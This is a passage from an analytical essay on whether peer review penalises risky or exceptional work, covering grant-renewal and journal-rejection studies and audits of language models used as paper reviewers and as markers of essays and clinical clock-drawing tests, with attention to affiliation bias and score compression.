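Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that earlier research confused novelty with risk. In 1984, two Australian doctors proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea was very novel, but the experiment to test it was straightforward. A project can also be risky without being new.

The study measured risk in four ways: a wide gap between a grant's most and least cited papers, findings that led later scientists to stop citing earlier work, a move away from the investigator's own previous research, and a choice of subjects nobody else in the same area was studying. The NIH renewed 45% of the grants. On each measure, the renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth.

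Some penalty for risk may be justified, so the authors looked for signs that this one was too large. They found that it was heavier for new investigators and tended to be heavier in more novel areas. They argue that a sensible funder would instead tolerate the most risk where it knows least, because it could learn the most from exploring there.

Whether reviewers are wrong to penalise risk more heavily in newcomers depends on what the score is for. A reviewer who is only estimating how well a project will do should rely more on the record of similar projects when there is less evidence about the investigator. If risky projects do worse on average, even accurate estimates would penalise risk more heavily in newcomers. The heavier penalty is a mistake only if the funder cares more about the chance of a breakthrough than about the average result. NIH reviewers mix these two aims, because they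 rate each proposal on five criteria and then give an overall score without a formula for combining them. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, has registered a field experiment to test whether other scoring methods would reveal an aversion to risk.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often. This could mean that risky applicants had to meet a higher standard. But if risky projects vary more in quality, those that meet the same standard can also do better on average. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare risky and less risky projects that only just won renewal.

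More recent evidence suggests that proposals similar to past winners have an advantage. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), proposals written with more help from language models were less distinctive but more likely to win funding from the NIH, whose reviewers are human as far as the researchers know. The researchers can only speculate about why these proposals did better, and clearer writing may have helped as much as familiar content.

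### Rejected papers that became highly cited

Scientists often tell stories about famous papers that journals rejected. *Nature*, for example, rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the four fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Judging peer review by these stories leads to the forecaster's dilemma, because they leave out the papers that journals were right to reject.

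Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, of which 808 were eventually published. The journals' judgments were sound on the whole. Manuscripts with worse reviews later received fewer citations, and those rejected without review received fewer than those sent to reviewers. Yet the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

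The rejection of all 14 top papers is no evidence that the journals were biased against outstanding work, because they accepted so few manuscripts overall. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post by the statistician Statsguy, gives an acceptance rate of 6.2%. If each of the top 14 papers had that same chance, the journals would have rejected all of them about 40% of the time. Counting only the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published raises the acceptance rate to 7.7% and lowers that figure to about a third.

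The rejection of all 14 top papers suggests that the journals had little ability to spot them. If each future top paper had had a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been only about 4%. This conclusion still needs some caution, because Siler and colleagues picked the top 14 after seeing the results.

Theodora Bloom, an editor at *The BMJ*, one of the three journals, wrote in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) that the journal looks for papers that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not for future citations, so an excellent laboratory study could be a poor fit. She added that editors made the 12 rejections without review, so those rejections are not evidence about reviewers.

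Researchers from *The BMJ* and the University of Manchester reported to the Peer Review Congress that the journal's editors were poor at predicting which manuscripts would be highly cited. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the editors scored between 0.02 and 0.27. Perhaps they overlooked useful signs, or perhaps a manuscript contains few signs of how popular it will become. Rejecting a manuscript that would later be highly cited would be suppression only if the editors had overlooked such signs.

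Editors also disagree about originality. *Desk Rejection Decisions* reports that when three co-editors of a public health journal independently screened the same 30 manuscripts, all three agreed on only 43% of them. Novelty and originality were among the main causes of disagreement. After seeing one another's opinions, they agreed on 67%, but each also rejected more manuscripts than before, so the added consistency did not make it easier for unusual papers to get through.

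### Counting the deserved rejections

Judging whether journals make many mistakes requires counting all their rejections. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where they had first submitted their published ecology papers, and obtained usable histories for 10,580 papers. Of the rejected papers that moved to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. At the average journal, a future high-impact paper was 23% as likely as an ordinary one to be rejected without review, and 41% as likely to be rejected after review.

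Even a filter this good makes some embarrassing mistakes. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 will have a high impact, and its editors reject 30% of the ordinary ones without review. They would turn away 270 ordinary papers and about 7 high-impact ones. Someone who heard only about those 7 might think the editors incompetent, although more than 97% of the papers they rejected were ordinary.

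*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a similar pattern at a journal of social simulation. Rejected manuscripts that other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for accepted papers.

These comparisons make the journals look somewhat better than they are. Papers in prominent journals attract citations partly because of where they appear, so a rejection lowers the citation count used to judge whether the rejection was deserved. Citations are also a poor measure of exceptional work because papers are cited for many reasons, and some citations come from critics. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) studied such citations in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*.

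Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers often take longer to gain recognition and vary more in how many citations they receive. They are less likely to be among the most cited papers in the first few years, and the extra citations they receive come from other fields. They also tend to appear in less prominent journals than expected. A study that counts citations too early will therefore classify some mistaken rejections of novel papers as deserved. The papers Paine and Fox studied came out between 2009 and 2015, so even the oldest had less than a decade to gather citations.

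The count excludes manuscripts that were never published. Most of these were probably weak, which would make the journals' record better than it looks, but nobody can check whether a few were exceptional. More evidence is missing for grants, because an author can take a rejected paper to another journal, whereas a scientist without money may be unable to do the research at all. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Any breakthroughs those projects would have led to are missing from citation records.

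## Language models as reviewers of research

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many peer reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. An LLM judge, meaning a model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects something, could underrate an exceptional paper because it comes from an obscure university, misjudge the paper's originality, or give it nearly the same score as every other paper.

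Researchers have so far found little evidence that LLM judges consistently penalize exceptional papers, and much more evidence that the judges struggle to tell exceptional papers from ordinary ones.

### The same paper from different universities

One of the tests for suppression described earlier changes only a case's class label. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading journal. The researchers gave each article an invented author with one of 40 names and one of four affiliations: Harvard, Stanford, or one of two little-known public universities, one in each of their states. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then acted as editor and reviewer in five separate tasks. The researchers repeated each combination 50 times and collected 402,500 responses.

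Moving a paper from a famous university to an obscure one lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The editor's rate of rejection without review did not measurably change. Gender and race changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less, but an obscure university raised the rejection rate by 1.6 percentage points more for women than for men.

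Naming any author seemed to help. GPT-4o mini recommended rejecting 8.2% of the anonymous versions, a higher rate than for either type of university. But that figure comes from only 500 responses, about 41 of them rejections, so chance could explain much of the gap.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. They showed each paper to the models under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and compared the scores. The results for four of the models on accepted papers show how much the effect varied:

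| Model | Higher score with the stronger university | Higher score with the weaker university | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models leaned towards the stronger universities, but most comparisons were ties. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which can reveal a preference too small to change the final whole-number score. By this measure, the stronger university won 68.6% of Ministral 8B's comparisons on accepted papers, up from 4.3%. The researchers call this a hidden bias. The result shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one, because a difference of a hundredth of a point counted as a win.

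Some of these differences were large enough to change a decision. QwQ 32B would have rejected about 10 of the 126 accepted papers with a weaker university's name on them, and about 4 with a stronger one's. Of the 126 papers that ICLR had rejected, it would have accepted about 22 with the weaker name and about 27 with the stronger one.

Models also often gave a paper a higher score if its author had 100 publications at leading venues than if the author had none, and seldom did the reverse. Several models favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. These preferences are a direct risk to an exceptional paper by an unknown author. Some models gave the affiliation as a reason. One wrote of Carnegie Mellon University, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign". In other cases, a model gave a lesser-known university the benefit of the doubt.

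*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that author identity made very little difference to LLM reviews, and that inflated scores and missed errors were larger problems. The other two audits did find effects, but these are small compared with the most striking result for human reviewers. Lu and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 65% of human reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when the only name shown was an unknown author's, and 23% when it was a Nobel laureate's. The comparison is rough because a Nobel prize is a much stronger signal than a university's name. Neither of the two audits gave the same papers to human reviewers, so they can't show whether the models were more or less biased than people.

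### When an affiliation is evidence

Howell and colleagues describe the effect of affiliation in their experiment as bias, because the papers were identical and the university's name carried no information about them. The researchers knew this, but nothing available to the model showed it. Outside an experiment, a university's name does carry some information about the training, equipment and colleagues behind a paper, so an accurate judge should give it some weight.

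As with the two schools in the earlier example, the label should count for less as the evidence about the individual paper improves. If papers from one university average 10 points better than papers from another on a 100-point scale, a 9-point gap might be accurate for a reviewer who has seen only the title. After a careful reading, a gap of only 1 point might be justified. A 1% penalty, which would lower a score of 80 to 79.2, could be within that limit.

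The gap should shrink this far because most of what an affiliation predicts is visible in the paper. Good training leads to a sound design and a clear argument, and a reader can assess both directly. The affiliation still adds information about things a reader cannot see in the paper, such as whether the authors carried out the experiment as described or left out analyses that failed, but it adds almost none for a mathematical proof.

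Even a small weight on the class does harm if the judge is wrong about the class. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. They estimate that the model gave academics at the obscure universities about 37% as many publications as academics at Harvard and Stanford, and gave them tenure (a permanent post) far less often. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

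The pattern across fields also suggests that part of the penalty was an error. Howell and colleagues point out that affiliation should be a better guide in biology, where research depends on expensive laboratories, than in the social sciences, where readers can often check the data and methods themselves. Yet the penalty on the editor's score was larger in the social sciences (1.7%) than in biology (1.1%). Each field had only three or four papers, so this difference is suggestive at best. A stronger test would show a model the abstract alone and then the full paper. An accurate judge would rely on the affiliation much less once it had the full paper.

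Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities. This should be easier with a model than with a person who has heard the work presented at a conference, but removing the names was not enough in their own experiment. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles, apparently because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. They had to reword the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the articles. Anonymity may therefore protect unknown authors less than it seems to, because the model can still recognise their well-known competitors.

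### Judging originality

Even when an editor removes affiliations, a reviewer still has to judge whether a paper is original. Lu and colleagues tested how well language models do this in finance. They had GPT-4o review papers presented at major conferences in 2024 and score each one for originality, significance, correctness and clarity. They then checked which papers appeared in the field's top three journals within two years. GPT-4o's training data ended before the conferences, and when asked whether a paper had been published, it seldom claimed to know.

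Papers that scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to reach a top journal. The scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Giving GPT-4o a referee guide that stresses importance did not help, and the newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the originality scores carry no information about editors' decisions, but only 18 of the 276 papers in their analysis reached a top journal, too few to support so firm a conclusion. The estimated effect of originality was close to zero, but within the margin of error, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score could raise the odds of publication by about 40% or lower them by nearly as much. For GPT-5, the estimated effect of the significance score was positive but also too uncertain to interpret. The safest reading is that these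 models were better at checking a paper than at judging its importance. If their originality scores were unrelated to what editors valued, original papers would sometimes gain and sometimes lose rather than be consistently penalized.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared models' ratings of papers with what happened to the papers after publication. They gave nine freely downloadable models the full text of papers from OpenReview, a website that publishes peer reviews. For some of these papers, they had citation counts and measures of novelty and disruption. A paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, and consolidating if they cite both.

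The best-performing model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, tended to give disruptive papers lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.21. Human reviewers did so less strongly, at −0.09. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that models penalise unusual papers more than people do. But disruptiveness accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the model's ratings. A paper can also be disruptive without being good, so the lower ratings may be deserved.

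The results for novelty are inconclusive. Akella and colleagues measured it by unusual combinations of earlier work, as did the study of journal submissions that found a preference for novel papers. Ratings from most models had a weak positive correlation with this measure, between 0.04 and 0.10, while human ratings had a correlation of −0.10. The signs of these correlations are hard to interpret because low values on the usual version of the measure indicate unusual combinations. If the researchers used the raw values, these models slightly favoured less novel papers.

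Ratings by gpt-oss-120b predicted citations slightly better than those of human reviewers. They correlated at 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human ratings. The model was also slightly better at identifying papers that would be among the 1% most cited in their field. Given one such paper and one other paper, both drawn at random, it would rate the top-1% paper higher 60% of the time, compared with 57% for human reviewers and 50% by chance.

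But the test of highly cited papers was unfair to the human reviewers. It included successes they had recognised, successes they had missed and papers they had overrated, but it left out the unsuccessful papers they had correctly rated low. Including those would have improved the human result. Neither the human reviewers nor the language models did much better than chance on this sample.

### Questions that look novel

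LLM judges can also overrate novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) derived the research questions behind published computer-science papers. They then gave several models the earlier work that had inspired those papers and asked each model to write five questions of its own. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions.

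For 50 of the cases, two human experts compared the authors' question with the best of five written by GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. They judged which question was less obvious:

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

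The LLM judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions is weak evidence of their quality, because five of them competed against one question from the authors. A judge that scored all six at random, with no ties, would rank one of GPT-5.5's questions first 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% could therefore reflect an inability to recognise the authors' question as much as a preference for machine-written ones. Either would put an author with an original question at a disadvantage.

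The experts complained that many machine-written questions were narrow. These questions were presented as gaps in the literature but were often small variations on one earlier paper. Gemini's ratings showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it how closely each question was tied to a single source. On a scale from 0 to 3 (most closely tied), GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. Gemini could therefore detect a weakness that its novelty judgments had not reflected. By the standard set out earlier, those judgments were an error and not caution, because the same model did better with the same information when the researchers asked it something more specific.

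The study is limited because it had only two experts, who agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and it tested research questions rather than finished papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite Shin and colleagues (2025) for a related concern that AI reviewers fail to recognise or reward novelty. A reviewer that pays little attention to originality gives an original paper no credit for it, even if it doesn't penalise new ideas, while one that mistakes superficial novelty for real originality gives weaker papers the same credit. In both cases the exceptional paper loses its advantage, though it scores no lower than it would have as an ordinary paper.

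### Scores that are too close together

LLM reviewers also tend to give papers similar scores. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), cited by Howell and colleagues, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found that reviews written entirely by LLMs showed severe scale compression and failed to separate good papers from bad ones. In the finance study, GPT-4o's overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4.

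A narrow range of scores can be right when the evidence is weak. In Akella and colleagues' first experiment, which gave models only the title, keywords and abstract, the best correlation with human scores was about 0.15. At that correlation, the most accurate predictions of the human scores would vary only about 15% as much as the scores do.

An ideal judge's estimates would cluster around the true average, but these models' scores did not. When the models were given a paper's full text, their average scores ranged from about 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while most human scores were between 3 and 7. The models also reported high confidence whether their scores were close to the human ones or far off, so they were not being cautious about papers they found hard to judge.

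The inflation made the models look good at rating excellent papers. Their scores were off by about 0.6 to 1.0 points on average for papers that people had rated from 7 to 10, but by 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers rated 3 or lower. A judge that gave every paper 8.5 would also come close on the best papers, without being able to recognise them. Telling gpt-oss-120b to use the scale more carefully and giving it more reasoning time cut its average error from 1.9 points to 1.1, but its scores were still bunched together.

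Whether compression hurts an exceptional paper depends on how an editor uses the scores. GPT-4o's scores fell in a narrow range but still helped to predict publication, so an editor who only ranks papers can use the small differences between them. An exceptional paper can lose its advantage when scores are rounded and most papers tie. If a conference has 1,000 submissions and room for 250, and a judge gives them all the same score, the best paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, like every other paper.

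Compression also reduces the AI's influence when an editor averages AI and human scores. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the AI's have one of 2.4. A paper rated three standard deviations above the mean would then score 36 points above it from a human reviewer but only 7.2 from the AI. An editor could fix this by rescaling both sets of scores to the same standard deviation before averaging them, but that would not help if the AI ranked the papers poorly.

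### Harsh verdicts on published papers

Newer models do not always inflate their scores. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current LLMs to review 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%), although every article had already passed editorial review.

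The average is weak evidence that the models suppress outstanding work, because they differed widely. One model made these recommendations for 17.5% of the articles and another for all 200, so the remaining two averaged 92.5%. If a model recommends major revision every time, its recommendation gives no information about a particular paper. Major revision is also far from rejection, and journals often publish papers after one.

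A harsh verdict may even be a sensible guess. Leading journals reject most submissions, so a reviewer that assumed the article was typical and learned little from reading it would usually be right to recommend rejection. To show that models penalise exceptional papers, Hamroun would also have needed to give them ordinary papers, since the models might review those just as harshly.

A second part of the experiment suggests that the models did not read closely enough to justify their severity towards papers that had satisfied editors. Hamroun planted one serious error of method or statistics in each article, which should have changed the verdict, and asked for new reviews. The models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these errors.

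These results, together with the inflated scores Akella and colleagues got from older models, make a fixed bias against good papers unlikely. How harsh an LLM review is depends heavily on the model and its instructions. For example, GPT-5's correctness scores for finance papers were on average 1.74 points out of 10 lower than GPT-4o's, but the two models predicted publication about equally well.

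### Good comments and good selection

King and Worthington's results seem to contradict this. They compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors send them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without labels showing which were human.

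The AI review won every overall comparison. King and Worthington report that it also won between 87% and 100% of comparisons on particular topics such as methods or theory. It made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also consult the manuscript.

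LLM judges may simply prefer LLM prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors, who compared ten pairs each, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The biologist Heng Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers cannot judge a review's depth. He points to a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

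Other evidence suggests a narrower lead. For the CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, expert scientists assessed every point in a set of reviews. By their assessments, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is still a strong result, because the comparison is with the best human reviewer rather than the average one.

These studies measured how useful the comments were. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, and Claude received the same instructions in one version of the experiment. As Turner notes, King and Worthington say their results do not cover peer review's other purpose, helping editors decide what to publish.

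A reviewer can write good comments from the paper alone, by checking whether the data support the conclusion, whether a step is missing, and whether a table is clear. To pick out an exceptional paper, a judge has to compare it with others and predict what it will change. Suppose a model finds ten real faults in an exceptional paper and ten in an ordinary one. Both authors get useful advice, but the fault count doesn't help the editor tell which paper is exceptional, because the likelihood ratio of "ten faults" is 1. An editor who relied on the count might even favour the ordinary paper, since an ambitious one gives a critic more to question.

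Lu and colleagues mention an early example of the difference, a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which an LLM found about half of the errors planted in short papers but was wrong more often than right when asked which of two abstracts was better. That model is long out of date, though the pattern resembles what Lu and colleagues found with GPT-5.

Models can have the same difficulty choosing among their own comments. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026) describes a system that lists up to 256 possible concerns about a paper and then cuts them down to a short report. The best possible selection of 32 concerns would have covered 79.3% of the issues that human reviewers raised, weighted by seriousness. Selection methods that saw only the paper covered 40–44%. The system generated most of the concerns that mattered to reviewers but often failed to select them.

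Authors noticed something similar at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to Li, authors preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in more categories than the reverse, but listed "weak big-picture judgement" among the AI's three main weaknesses. The conference had asked the AI only for comments, not scores or recommendations. The economics journal *Econometrica* also limits the AI's role, using a tool to look for technical and presentational problems in papers it has already conditionally accepted.

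Lu and colleagues would apply this division generally, with models checking correctness and people judging a paper's contribution. Their study gives a reason to distrust the models' judgment of contribution, but it cannot show that people judge it better, because the outcome being predicted was itself a human decision, which made editors right by definition. Editors at *The BMJ* were also poor at predicting which manuscripts would be highly cited. In a fair comparison, people and models would score the same new papers. Several years later, researchers would count how many exceptional papers each had identified and how many ordinary ones each had mistaken for exceptional.

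## Language models as markers of essays and clinical tests

Judging a research paper partly means predicting its influence, which takes years to check. Essays and clinical tests are easier to study because a trained person and an LLM can mark the same work against the same written criteria. Researchers can then compare their marks at every level of quality, including the highest and lowest.

LLM markers often mark the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human marks, and part of the shortfall for the strongest work arises because some models mark all work harshly. On some tests, these causes don't explain the whole pattern, but the rest seems to come more from the models' difficulty in telling good work from very good work than from excessive caution.

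### An audit of 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 school essays in English from a public collection called ASAP. Each model marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but added the comparison of weak and strong essays later as an exploratory analysis.

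Some models marked much more harshly than others. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every essay's mark doesn't change the correlation, so a school that chose a model by its correlation would not notice how harsh it was.

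Sunkavalli then sorted the ENEM essays into fifths by their human score. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of the shortfall for the strongest essays reflects low marking overall, since the average across all models and essays was 88 points below the human score. Relative to that average difference, the models marked the strongest fifth about 128 points lower and the weakest fifth about 150 points higher.

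### Separating compression from human error

Sunkavalli calls the ENEM figures upper bounds because the human scores contain errors too. Some of the essays with the highest human scores had a generous marker, so a fair second marker would be expected to score the top group lower, an effect known as regression to the mean. Even a judge that knew every essay's true quality would therefore appear to underrate that group. The ENEM collection has only one human score per essay, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the gap arose this way.

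Two trained raters marked each ASAP essay independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the models' marks with the second rater's. If an essay reached the top group only because the first rater was generous, the second rater's score will not share that error, so the second rater's average is a fair measure of each group's quality. A model is compressing the scale if its marks fall further below that average as the groups get stronger.

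As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater's scores with the second's in the same groups. Where the models showed compression, the first rater's scores rose further above the second's in the stronger groups, as regression to the mean predicts. This is the opposite of the models' pattern, so the sorting into groups could not have produced that pattern.

After this check, all 11 models still showed compression on two of the four sets of essays, with a median slope of −0.72 on the set scored over a 5-point range and −3.28 on the set scored over a 12-point range. There was no compression on another set. On the last, which consisted of long narratives, the pattern reversed, with the models treating strong essays more favourably than weak ones. A school therefore has to test for compression on its own exam.

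### How widely marks should vary

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) looks for compression by comparing the standard deviation of a model's scores with that of human consensus scores. This comparison rules out human error as the cause of a difference, but it doesn't rule out justified caution, because a narrower range can be correct when the evidence is weak, as it can for scores of research papers.

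*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead used a slope, which is the average number of levels a judge's score rises when the human score rises by one. Five judges rated 258 essays by learners of English on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, from 1 to 5. Three were LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and two were versions of Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each level and writes no text. The human score was the rounded average of two ratings.

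The slopes ran from 0.29 to 0.44. At a slope of 0.37, two essays that people place two levels apart differ by only about 0.7 levels in the judge's scores. A slope of 1 would reproduce the human differences in full, but when Rao and Callison-Burch compared one human rater with the other, the slope was 0.50, because the raters often disagreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that that comparison favors the judges, because an average of two ratings contains less error than a single rating. If the two raters' errors are independent, a third person with the same accuracy would have a slope of about 0.67 against their average.

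Even so, a judge can have a low slope without being too cautious. If a judge shrinks its estimates by the ideal amount, its slope equals the square of its correlation with the human scores. One version of Jev had a correlation of about 0.48 with the average human rating, so its ideal slope was about 0.23, but its actual slope was 0.37. This comparison is rough, because the correlation uses ranks within each trait and the slope pools all six traits, but it suggests that Jev's scores were spread more widely than its accuracy justified.

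The ENEM results point the same way. Sunkavalli tried to correct the models' marks by using 100 essays with human scores:

| Correction | Typical error in points (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 160 |
| Rescale along a straight line | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 178 |

Matching the distribution stretches the models' marks to the same range as the human ones, which undoes the compression. It also produced a larger error than adding a constant. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting (fitting chance features of the 100 essays). But with a correlation of 0.52 and a standard deviation of about 180 in the human scores, stretching would produce an error of about 176 however many essays were available. Stretching would have given brilliant students higher marks but made the marks less accurate overall, much as the tighter limit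 did for Clemente's batting average.

The models' larger faults were harsh marking and a limited ability to tell essays apart. On most of the ASAP sets, even the best model agreed less well with one human rater than the other human did. The second human had read the same essays, so the models probably missed evidence in them, which can lower the scores of the best essays. But the human raters had been trained to apply the scale, while the models had only a written guide.

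Harshness alone can cause many marking errors. On one ASAP set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the median model wrongly failed 66% of all essays, judged by the second rater's scores, compared with 4% for the first rater. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, adding one level to every score GPT-5.6 Luna gave raised its exact agreement with the human scores from 14.1% to 46.8%, close to the 51.4% between human raters. Adding a constant barely changes the slope, so compression was not the main reason for the low agreement.

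All these statistics also depend on which work researchers mark. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient for that judge ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A slope or correlation from one exam may therefore not apply to another.

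### Scoring clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 of these drawings to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with a written description of each score. The sample had 100 drawings at each score except 0, for which only 97 were available. For comparison, they also trained image-recognition models on other drawings from the same source.

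GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about as often as the best trained model (91%). But it often missed the exact score at the ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to only 34 of the 97 unrecognisable drawings and a 1 to 57 of them. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 accurate drawings and a 4 to 60.

Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a wrong score for a perfect drawing can only be too low. The same limit applies to the trained model, so comparing the two allows for it. Such errors made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, so GPT-5 compressed the scale more, though not enormously.

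Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could award top scores but tended not to, citing 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but received a 5. The same figures suggest instead that GPT-5 could not tell perfect drawings from nearly perfect ones. A marker that recognised perfect drawings but was reluctant to give a 5 would give few 5s, mostly to the right drawings. GPT-5 gave a 5 slightly more often to drawings that deserved a 4 than to those that deserved a 5, so its top score was no evidence that a drawing was perfect rather than nearly so.

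Reluctance is a more plausible explanation at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1, a likelihood ratio of about 17. It could evidently tell many of these drawings apart but set too strict a standard for a 0. Base rates might justify some of that strictness in ordinary use, because only 97 of the roughly 12,700 drawings in the test set, fewer than 1%, were unrecognisable.

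These errors also matter less clinically than they first appear to. The researchers counted a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 does not affect the screening result. GPT-5.4 made a more serious error by giving scores of 3 or less to 55% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested two possible explanations for GPT-5's compression. The model might have lacked examples of what each score looks like, so they added 30 scored drawings, five per level. The medical wording might also have made the model cautious, so they removed that wording and presented the task as rating image quality.

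| Instructions to GPT-5 | Average error | Perfect drawings given a 5 | Unrecognisable drawings given a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions only | 0.67 | 22% | 35% |
| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 52% | 41% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 5% | 37% |

Examples helped a great deal at the top of the scale but only a little at the bottom. Removing the clinical wording made the scores worse overall, which is evidence against medical caution as the cause of the compression. The compression also appeared in the scores for 386 drawings from patients in Thailand.

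### Possible causes

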